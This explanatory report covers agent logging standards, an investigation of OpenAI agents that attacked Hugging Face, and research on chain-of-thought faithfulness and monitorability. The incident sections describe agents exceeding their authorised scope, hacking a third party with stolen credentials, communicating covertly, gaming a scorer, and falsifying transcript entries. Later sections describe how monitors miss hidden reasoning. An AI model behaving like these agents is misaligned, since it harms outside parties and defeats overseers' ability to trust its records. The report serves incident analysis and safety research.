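OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a list of fields. A span can contain other spans. For an agent, an outer "invoke_agent" span covers the run and contains a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. The tool's name usually follows the operation in the span's name, as documentation from the log storage vendor Axiom shows. When one agent calls another, the monitoring software vendor Honeycomb advises that the caller record the handover and the second agent record its own steps under its own name. An investigator can then tell which of the two opened a file.

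OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives each field a requirement level. The type of operation and the model's provider are required. The agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the data source are required when available or applicable. Recommended fields include the exact model that answered, its randomness setting and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). These would help someone repeat a step later.

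Standing instructions and the messages sent to the model are "Opt-In", meaning that software should record them only if the user switches on recording. A tool's result reaches the model in the messages of its next call, so unless someone has switched on message recording, the log lacks retrieved text as the model received it. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, so software can also record arguments and results with the tool call itself. An operator needs to check before an incident whether its own software does so.

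The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for generative AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a separate span for retrieval in 1.40. The project then moved the generative AI conventions to a new repository, and the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026 and still marked the conventions as "Development". Existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep doing so until someone changes a setting, so two agents in the same firm may describe the same action with different fields.

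### One retrieval in the payroll run

The log entry for the purchasing agent opening the spreadsheet might look like this, with invented values and field names in plain words. The firm has turned on logging for arguments but not for messages or results.

```
invoke_agent purchasing-assistant     09:14:02.1 - 09:14:31.8
  chat example-model                  09:14:11.4 - 09:14:14.0
    input tokens: 3,180   output tokens: 74
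  execute_tool read_file              09:14:14.1 - 09:14:14.3
    arguments: Payroll/rates_2026.xlsx
    result: (not recorded)
  chat example-model                  09:14:14.4 - 09:14:17.9
    input tokens: 4,060   output tokens: 91
```

The log shows which tool ran, when it ran and which file it opened. The token counts also help estimate how much of the file reached the model. The second call to the model had 880 more input tokens than the first, and up to 74 of those may be the model's own previous output. If the software removed nothing else from the context between the calls, that leaves between 806 and 880 tokens for the file. If a row with a name and a salary takes about 15 tokens, all 240 rows would take 3,600, so the software must have cut the file short and the model received fewer than 60 rows.

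| Question | This log | The same log with messages and results |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool, when, with what arguments? | yes | yes |
| How much of the file reached the model? | an estimate | yes |
| Whose salaries? | no | yes |
| What was the call for? | no | the model's stated reason, if the reasoning text is available |
| Which passage led to the call? | no | no |
| Was the folder off limits? | no | only the wording of the instruction |

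### The Medicare run

Neither the Act nor the format would have guaranteed the records needed in the Medicare case. The Act's logging duties did not cover OpenAI's agent, because looking up a spending figure is not a high-risk use, and they were still almost 18 months from taking effect. If they had applied, the six-month minimum would have preserved the agent's log until December, well after OpenAI's email of 10 September. But OpenAI evidently still had its record of the run. The log from the portal's web server was more likely to have disappeared, and Article 12 does not cover ordinary web servers. OpenTelemetry's default fields would have preserved the order and times of the agent's tool calls but not the messages containing the files, so reviewers with only those fields could not have searched the text for credentials. Article 21 would have made more difference than Article 12, because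 an authority entitled to use it could have asked for the agent's log instead of depending on OpenAI's summary.

### How much to keep

Full logs are worth keeping because nobody knows in advance which text will matter. OpenAI documented the Medicare entry 54 days after it happened, so a developer that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had no transcript of it to review. The legal minimum of six months can also be too short. OpenAI's review is to go back to November 2025, but a company that kept its logs for only six months could have gone back no further than April 2026 when October came.

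Storing the text an agent has read can both help and harm the people whose data it contains. The 240 employees would want the firm to be able to tell them whose salaries the model received, and the firm needs the text to do that. But storing it puts a second copy of the salaries in the log, the kind of exposure that *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns of. If the log also contains a working password, anyone who breaks into the log can use the password. Data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act and can limit how long a firm keeps such material. Companies that sign up for zero data retention also have their own confidentiality reasons for not storing it.

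Storage costs can rise faster than the length of a run. The messages field holds the whole chat history, which grows with every round. If each round adds $m$ tokens, a log that stores the whole history at each of $T$ model calls contains

$$m + 2m + \dots + Tm = \frac{m\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 200 rounds of 1,000 tokens each, that makes 20.1 million tokens, about a hundred times the 200,000 in the final transcript. Storing only what is new in each round avoids the repetition, but investigators then have to reconstruct the context, and the log must note every point at which the software shortened it. OpenTelemetry used to record each message as a separate event. It changed this in version 1.37 because, as Greptime explains, long conversations produced a flood of events that were hard to search and connect.

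Firms can try to remove sensitive passages before storing a log, but passwords and salaries are difficult for software to recognise, as OpenAI's changing account of the credentials suggests. Removal also destroys evidence of what the agent took. A more promising compromise is to keep times, tool names and token counts for long periods, and to store the full text separately for a shorter time, with access limited to a few people. The shorter period would still have to exceed the 54 days that OpenAI needed.

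Another option is to store a fingerprint of each result, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. Investigators who suspect that the model received a certain file can compute a fingerprint from their copy and compare it with the stored one. This works only if their copy is the same version and they know how much of the file the software passed to the model.

The risk of keeping a full log also depends on what the agent can open. If the purchasing agent's account couldn't read the Payroll folder, the firm could have logged the entire run without copying any salaries.

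## The Hugging Face attack: reading agents' reasons from 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, including their raw reasoning text, and let three outside researchers study about 1,300 of them. The agents had written at length about what they were doing and why, but the researchers still had to infer much of the explanation. They relied on AI analysts for most of the reading.

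In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. On 7 July OpenAI had begun running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose safeguards against hacking OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But on 8 July some of them began leaving messages for others in an internal service that supplies software packages, and about 1,200 eventually used it as a message board. Agents also found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, using login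 credentials they had found exposed online, and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### Six days on site

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

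They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The questions covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later.

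The investigators had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading. For each of twelve subjects, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, it read every transcript in pieces, listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An AI analyst then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and reported its conclusions. The three researchers read many of these reports, many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts.

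They also measured how complete their evidence was, which OpenAI had not done in its published statements on the Medicare run. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They drew messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the first set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule meant to catch every agent that had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set.

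The investigators traced 99 out of 100 random messages to a likely author in the larger set. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. This is good evidence for the estimate that the set covers the agents behind more than 95% of the activity. But many of these transcripts have gaps or end early, so the investigators could read a little over 90% of the activity.

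The fuller evidence also helped the investigators correct mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

### Why the agents joined

ExploitGym hides a string of characters, called a flag, behind the target software, and an agent proves it has broken in by submitting the flag. Within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to obtain valid flags without breaking in. But under the task instructions, only the specified flaw would count. The agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

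Much of the work on the board therefore aimed to satisfy or fool a check that did not exist. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack grew out of this work. Agents were trying to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face and learn from them how the scorer worked.

The investigators took 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. They had AI analysts tag each agent with every motive its reasoning expressed.

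| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags overlap heavily, with an average of almost four per agent. Since 97 agents had the scorer tag and 89 had the solutions tag, at least 86 had both. These counts can't show which motive mattered more, so the analysts also chose a primary motive for each agent. The primary motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

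The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might look for records of other runs to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. A moderate error in one direction would be enough to explain the difference between the two groups. If the analysts put one in three solution-seekers in the scorer group and made no errors in the other direction, the true figures would be 45% for each.

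Other evidence supports the scorer motive, though. The agents already had a way to obtain flags, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been of little use to them. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it had been told to attack. It sent others to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none. A claim about an agent's purpose should predict this kind of behavior. But the agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

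Many agents had no clear plan for using what they found. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that even records of failed runs "could have novel exploration". Its purpose was broader than either of the two leading tags suggests. Broad purposes like this help explain why 44 agents received the tag for opportunistic exploration.

It is also hard to tell how much the agents were motivated by helping others. Wijk and colleagues say the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and they found some that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. But the analysts tagged only 21 of the 100 agents with this motive. Some of the agents that took risks also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail anyway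 gives up little by helping, so its help is weak evidence of concern for others. Other cases were stronger evidence, such as agents that shared discoveries with no apparent benefit to themselves.

These are all stated motives, and only separate experiments can test whether a model's stated reason produced its action. A direct test would be to rerun the same agents without the messages about the scorer and count how many still join.

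### Whether the agents recognised a limit

In the Medicare case, it was unclear what limit the model had been given. The ExploitGym instructions were to use one specified flaw in one target, so attacking another company was plainly outside the task.

The investigators had AI classifiers search 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the early set of 285, for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often said so in their reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack outside the intended scope but gave reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

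Wijk and colleagues make the general claim that the agents "knew" the attack was out of scope, but their sample is small for a claim about 700 agents. If 30 random transcripts contain no agent that considered the attack permitted, the share of all agents that did could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 10 transcripts, it could be as high as about 26%. The investigators also don't report how many of the sampled agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. The evidence shows that many agents recognised the limit, but not that nearly all of them did.

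For the agents that wrote that the attack was out of scope, the evidence is better than in most cases, because that statement became part of the model's input for its next action. This is true even if the statement does not describe the computation that produced it. In the payroll run, by contrast, the limit never appeared in the reasoning text.

One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and it decided not to take part. The investigators only paraphrase its reasoning, because OpenAI allowed them to publish no more than thirty passages of raw reasoning text. Refusals like this were apparently rare, as more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around that time quickly joined in.

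A few agents set themselves narrower limits. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it considered this ethically risky, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A third vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. This third agent had the same handle on the board as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials. If they were the same agent, as the investigators' tracing of handles suggests, it considered emailing the owner off limits but was willing to pass on credentials that other users had exposed.

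A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify and did not look for another way to report what it had seen.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified, so these transcripts don't accurately record what happened. The falsifications that investigators found were only small tests, and were easy to recognise once they knew what to look for. In the cases they examined, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in altering their transcripts, or around half under a looser definition.

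The figure of 96 is a minimum. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit. They then designed a search for falsified entries, but it still missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board. More thorough falsification could leave no visible trace. The investigators think it unlikely that this happened, because they would expect to see attempts that were better than crude tests but short of a perfect forgery, and they found none.

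Some of the recorded tool results were false, and the agents often described the falsification openly in their reasoning. They seemed uninterested in disguising that reasoning, and a search for attempts to do so found none. The reasoning text could therefore expose false entries that would have misled someone who read only the list of tool calls, a reversal of the usual practice of trusting tool results over the model's own text.

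OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published the same day, seems to conflict with this. The company says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues say the falsified entries were in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scoring model would have used records of that kind. Neither report explains the difference. OpenAI may keep a separate record for its monitors, or it may have been referring to attempts to change old entries, none of which the investigators saw succeed.

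The message board was not entirely secure either. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service that hosted it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, though they lacked transcripts from the final days before the copy.

Records held by another organisation are the best protection against such changes. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts also show agents losing access that day. The investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for many technical details of the intrusion, and concentrated on what they could learn only from the transcripts, such as how agents had reasoned and worked together.

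The investigators also partly reconstructed the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they hid known times and tried to recover them, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so the order of two actions is less certain near the start or end of a run.

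### AI analysts from a model in the attack

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did most of the analysis. The investigators describe three dangers in relying on the model.

The analysts made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Together, the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check in six days.

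The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the board. An analyst with this bias could easily miscount motives, for example by accepting "helping peers" or "research" as an agent's reason when the agent was rationalising.

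The third danger is deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognised as unwanted, and reading their transcripts might have made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators found no lie in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. A second opinion from the same model gives little protection, because it may share the first analyst's bias. It would be better for people to classify a random sample of the 100 agents without seeing the model's tags, then compare the results. A model from another developer could also classify all 100.

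Several of the main findings therefore combine what the investigators could see with a further judgment:

| Finding | Seen in the records | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | tool calls and reasoning in each transcript | which actions count as joining, as judged by an AI classifier |
| The scorer was the main motive | reasoning text that mentions the scorer | which of several motives came first |
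| The agents knew the attack was out of scope | statements to that effect in some transcripts | that the same is true of most participants |
| The agents rarely tried to deceive people | a few misleading descriptions of malicious uploads | that the analysts missed nothing worse |
| Something outside the agents stopped many of them on 12 July | many transcripts ending at about 01:30 UTC | that they had not simply used up their budgets |

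The investigators could not test most of these inferences by experiment, because OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, before they arrived. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. Nobody could rerun the model with one message on the board changed, or test whether a stricter instruction would have kept it out. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

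### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI could examine evidence that the outsiders could not, most importantly its training records. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. It also says that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. Its evidence is better for some of these causes than for others.

The evidence on impossible tasks is the most striking. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that an unsolved task came up there, relative to a solved one, was

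$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

A difference this large is unlikely to be a coincidence. But an agent that can't solve its task also works longer, which gives it more time to find the board. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of being stuck from that of having more time.

OpenAI shows that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part in the message board. The company set the allowances, so the agents' own choices can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that longer runs raised the risk, but weaker evidence that *training* the model to persist did so, because testing that would require giving a less persistent model the same tasks and allowances. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the persistent research model, but OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model. If 95% of all the agents it launched ran on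 the research model, they were no more likely than the others to take part in the attack.

OpenAI calls the cheating "reward hacking", which means earning a reward in training or passing a test in a way the designers did not intend. The company had AI systems review the reasoning text and actions from past training runs, and found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common over the training that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow. It took control of the machine to change the time, and also received a reward.

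These examples show that training sometimes reinforced behaviour like that seen in July, and the upward trend is what one would expect if that reinforcement had an effect. The model might still have behaved similarly without those faulty rewards, and OpenAI does not report training a comparable model without them. Part of the trend could also come from the model writing more openly about cheating, which would make cheating easier for a reviewer to find.

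The history of the message board suggests another cause. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day and began to reply. The research model was in training while this board existed. In one of the training runs behind the model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit first came from training with an official collaboration tool and that reinforcement then made the idea of a message board "more evident".

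The July transcripts can neither confirm nor rule this out. OpenAI had wiped the old board on 6 July, and the agent that started the new one wrote about the idea as if it were new. But in a transcript, a habit learned in training could look exactly like a new idea. A better test, which OpenAI does not report running, would be to give the same tasks to a version of the model saved before the old board existed. If that version started boards just as often, the May episode would matter less.

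After the incident, OpenAI ran one experiment on the agents' context, measuring how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. Those instructions encourage staying within bounds, so the result suggests that context strongly influenced the model's behavior. But the instructions and software changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible. OpenAI also does not say which model it tested.

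The two reports also disagree about motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues say most of them were looking for information about the scorer. For the reasons given above, their count is weak evidence, but OpenAI offers no count. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that already had valid flags and wanted to know how to get credit for them.

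OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the behaviour before the attack. In late May a team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

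### The terms of access

Critics argue that the outside investigation was less independent than its title suggests. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, supplied the computing and could remove any non-public information from the text except the scope and terms of the work. It also decides whether to invite the same investigators back after the next incident. Transport accident investigators can usually compel companies to provide evidence. The limits on this investigation excluded the training episodes in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, both of which might have shown whether the July attack was part of a pattern.

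Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance doesn't cover details that matter to other conclusions readers may want to draw. Some of the removed material concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues also say that OpenAI had them remove some numerical details about the runs. Such details could help an outsider judge the company's claims about causes.

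In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. They say these considerations influenced their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and inviting them back twice when they said their evidence was incomplete. Without those extra visits, they would not have learned that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

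The argument for accepting such terms is that without them, there would probably have been no outside investigation in August. The investigators did publish findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified records and the agents' near-total failure to alert anyone. But a company that can end the arrangement at any time has influence over the report even if it removes nothing, and although a footnote discloses this, readers can't tell how the report would otherwise have read.

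In July, METR had proposed questions for investigating an agent's behaviour after an incident. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match ones in that proposal. The agreed questions omit three of its topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. OpenAI's technical report partly addresses the third. To find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances, investigators would need OpenAI to unlock the research model so they could run it again.

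## Hint experiments: whether the stated reason is the real one

Wijk and colleagues could count the reasons the Hugging Face agents wrote down, but they could not test whether those reasons produced the actions. In a laboratory, researchers can supply part of the real reason themselves and then check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. They call a stated reason "faithful" if it matches what produced the answer or action.

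### One question, with and without a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and two DeepSeek models on multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a different option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) mentioned using the hint.

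They used six types of hint:

| Hint | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | a remark that a user or an expert favours option A |
| Consistency | an earlier turn in which the model appears to have answered A already |
| Visual pattern | solved examples with a mark beside each correct option, then a question with the mark beside A |
| Metadata | tags around the question that list A as the answer |
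| Grader | a piece of scoring code that accepts only A |
| Unauthorised access | a statement that the model has gained access it shouldn't have, and that the answer is A |

Suppose a chemistry question has four options and the model, without a hint, picks C. The researchers then add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model switches to A, so the question counts. The chain of thought scores 1 if the model writes that the professor is probably right and chooses A for that reason, and 0 if the model gives only chemical arguments for A.

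Models also change their answers by chance, so the score needs a correction. Imagine 200 such questions, with 40 answers that move to the hinted option and 8 that move to one of the other two. The hint gave no reason to choose those two, so the 8 are noise, or about 4 per option. Roughly 4 of the 40 answers would then have moved to the hinted option anyway. If 9 chains of thought admit using the hint, the corrected rate is

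$$\frac{9}{40 - 8/2} = 25\%.$$

According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of agents' tool calls, Anthropic found that models acknowledged the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases. The rate varied widely by type of hint. In an earlier version of the test, which Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model acknowledged sycophancy hints 60% of the time and never acknowledged grader hints.

### What an omission shows

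Someone who read only the chemical arguments would think that chemistry had led the model to A, and would miss the hint that changed its answer. The chemical statements may still be true, and the model may still have used them. The test doesn't measure how often reasoning text leaves out a cause in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the hints and kept only the questions where the hints worked.

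*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning should not be called unfaithful at all, because the label assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out as a step-by-step account that includes every influence. This is a fair objection to using the hint rate to grade the whole text. But it is less helpful to an investigator, who usually wants to know the one influence that changed what the agent did, and these texts omitted that influence.

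Such tests leave most questions out of the score because the cue does not change the model's answer. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many also failed to mention the cue in those cases. The study counts this omission as hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too strict because a cue that did not change the answer may not belong in an explanation of it.

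An operator who receives only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, could easily miss an admission that the full reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open model, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 62.7% of cases with unauthorised-access hints and 38.7% of cases with sycophancy hints.

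Percentages from different hint studies are hard to compare. A keyword search counts any mention of a hint, whether or not the model relied on it. An earlier study used an AI judge on the full reasoning and found that sycophancy hints were acknowledged least often, at 53.9%, although they show the smallest gap between reasoning and answer in the keyword search. *Lie to Me* (2026) used Anthropic's six hint types but worded several more explicitly, which it notes may have made models both follow and acknowledge them more often.

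### Clues that are hard to use silently

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning. METR argued that such simple hints reveal little about behaviour that requires planning, and tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

METR first dealt with a problem in Anthropic's original test, which treated a switch from a wrong answer to the hinted correct one as proof that the model had used the hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If 30 of those 52 answers had switched after a hint, about half of the switches might have happened without it, and in those cases a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate. Anthropic's later correction for chance helps, but it assumes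 that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option, which isn't true of a model that has already ruled out two of them.

METR therefore collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess. For each of three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B), it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one of these problems when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

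The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To find out which clues a model could decode without writing out its reasoning, METR asked it to give each clue's answer immediately and estimated the probability that it would be right. If the probability was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as one that requires written reasoning.

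METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue. It found only three possible cases in which a model neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This is a much better result than Anthropic's, partly because METR used a looser standard. It counted reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the clue *or* contained every major step. The models did not reliably acknowledge even hard clues. METR gives the invented example of a model that writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then does the rest of the clue's arithmetic correctly. Its text shows how it calculated the answer but misstates where the numbers came from. If an agent has read a forbidden file, the source of its information may be what an investigator most needs to know.

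METR also tested whether a second model, OpenAI's o3, could detect when a run had used a clue. METR gave o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The model flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It flagged about 99% even when the clue needed no written reasoning, since an answer without a proper solution is suspicious.

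Even with those error rates, most flags would be wrong if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the 9,900 runs that did not, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

The setting was also artificial. Without extra prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them. This prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The comparison runs, in which the models used no clue, came from easier problems with no clue in the prompt, so the detector may have responded partly to those differences.

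METR's result supports trusting reasoning text more when an investigator is asking about complex behaviour than about simple behaviour. The Hugging Face attack took many dependent steps, and an agent could hardly have planned it without writing much of the plan down. But opening the payroll spreadsheet took one easy step, and recognising that a folder is off limits is a simple judgement that a model could make without writing anything. METR expects that reasoning text may be quite unfaithful for simple behaviour, such as letting a protected characteristic affect the review of a job application.

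### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI has moved from asking whether a model's reasoning is faithful to asking whether a reader can tell from it what the model is doing. It described its tests in a December 2025 paper and released many of them in April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. The monitor, usually another model, can fail because the chain of thought omits the relevant information or expresses it in a form the monitor can't understand.

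Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. The text leaves out a step, but any monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow the reasoning.

The tests fall into three groups. Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect. Process tests ask whether it can identify the steps the model took, for example the chain of smaller results in a proof. Outcome-property tests ask whether it can recognise some property of the result. For the process and outcome tests, the score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears:

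$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. Intervention tests use a modified version of this score because a model may also misbehave in some runs without the intervention.

A monitorability score can also fall because of how it is measured. In the December paper, monitorability seemed to drop late in one training run on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then. The researchers ran each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept the problems on which sandbagging seemed to increase. But even when the intervention has no effect, about half of the problems will show an increase by chance. So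 late in training, the monitor was mostly tested on problems where there was no real effect to detect.

They solve this by choosing the problems using 18 runs from each condition and calculating the score from the other 12, so that a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. When they reanalysed the sandbagging test this way, too few problems remained late in training to report a score. Other developers can use the same method with the released tests, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. It finds that a model called Beam is level with GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks.

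### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. This greater control removes some of the reassurance OpenAI had offered earlier that year in its post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

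*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, the company's safety report on the model, as saying that monitorability fell in the standard tests. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decline "substantial" and says it appears across most lengths of output. In separate tests, OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, and its monitors sometimes missed what the model did. OpenAI stresses that evidence of such misses comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, but that caveat doesn't apply to the decline in the standard tests.

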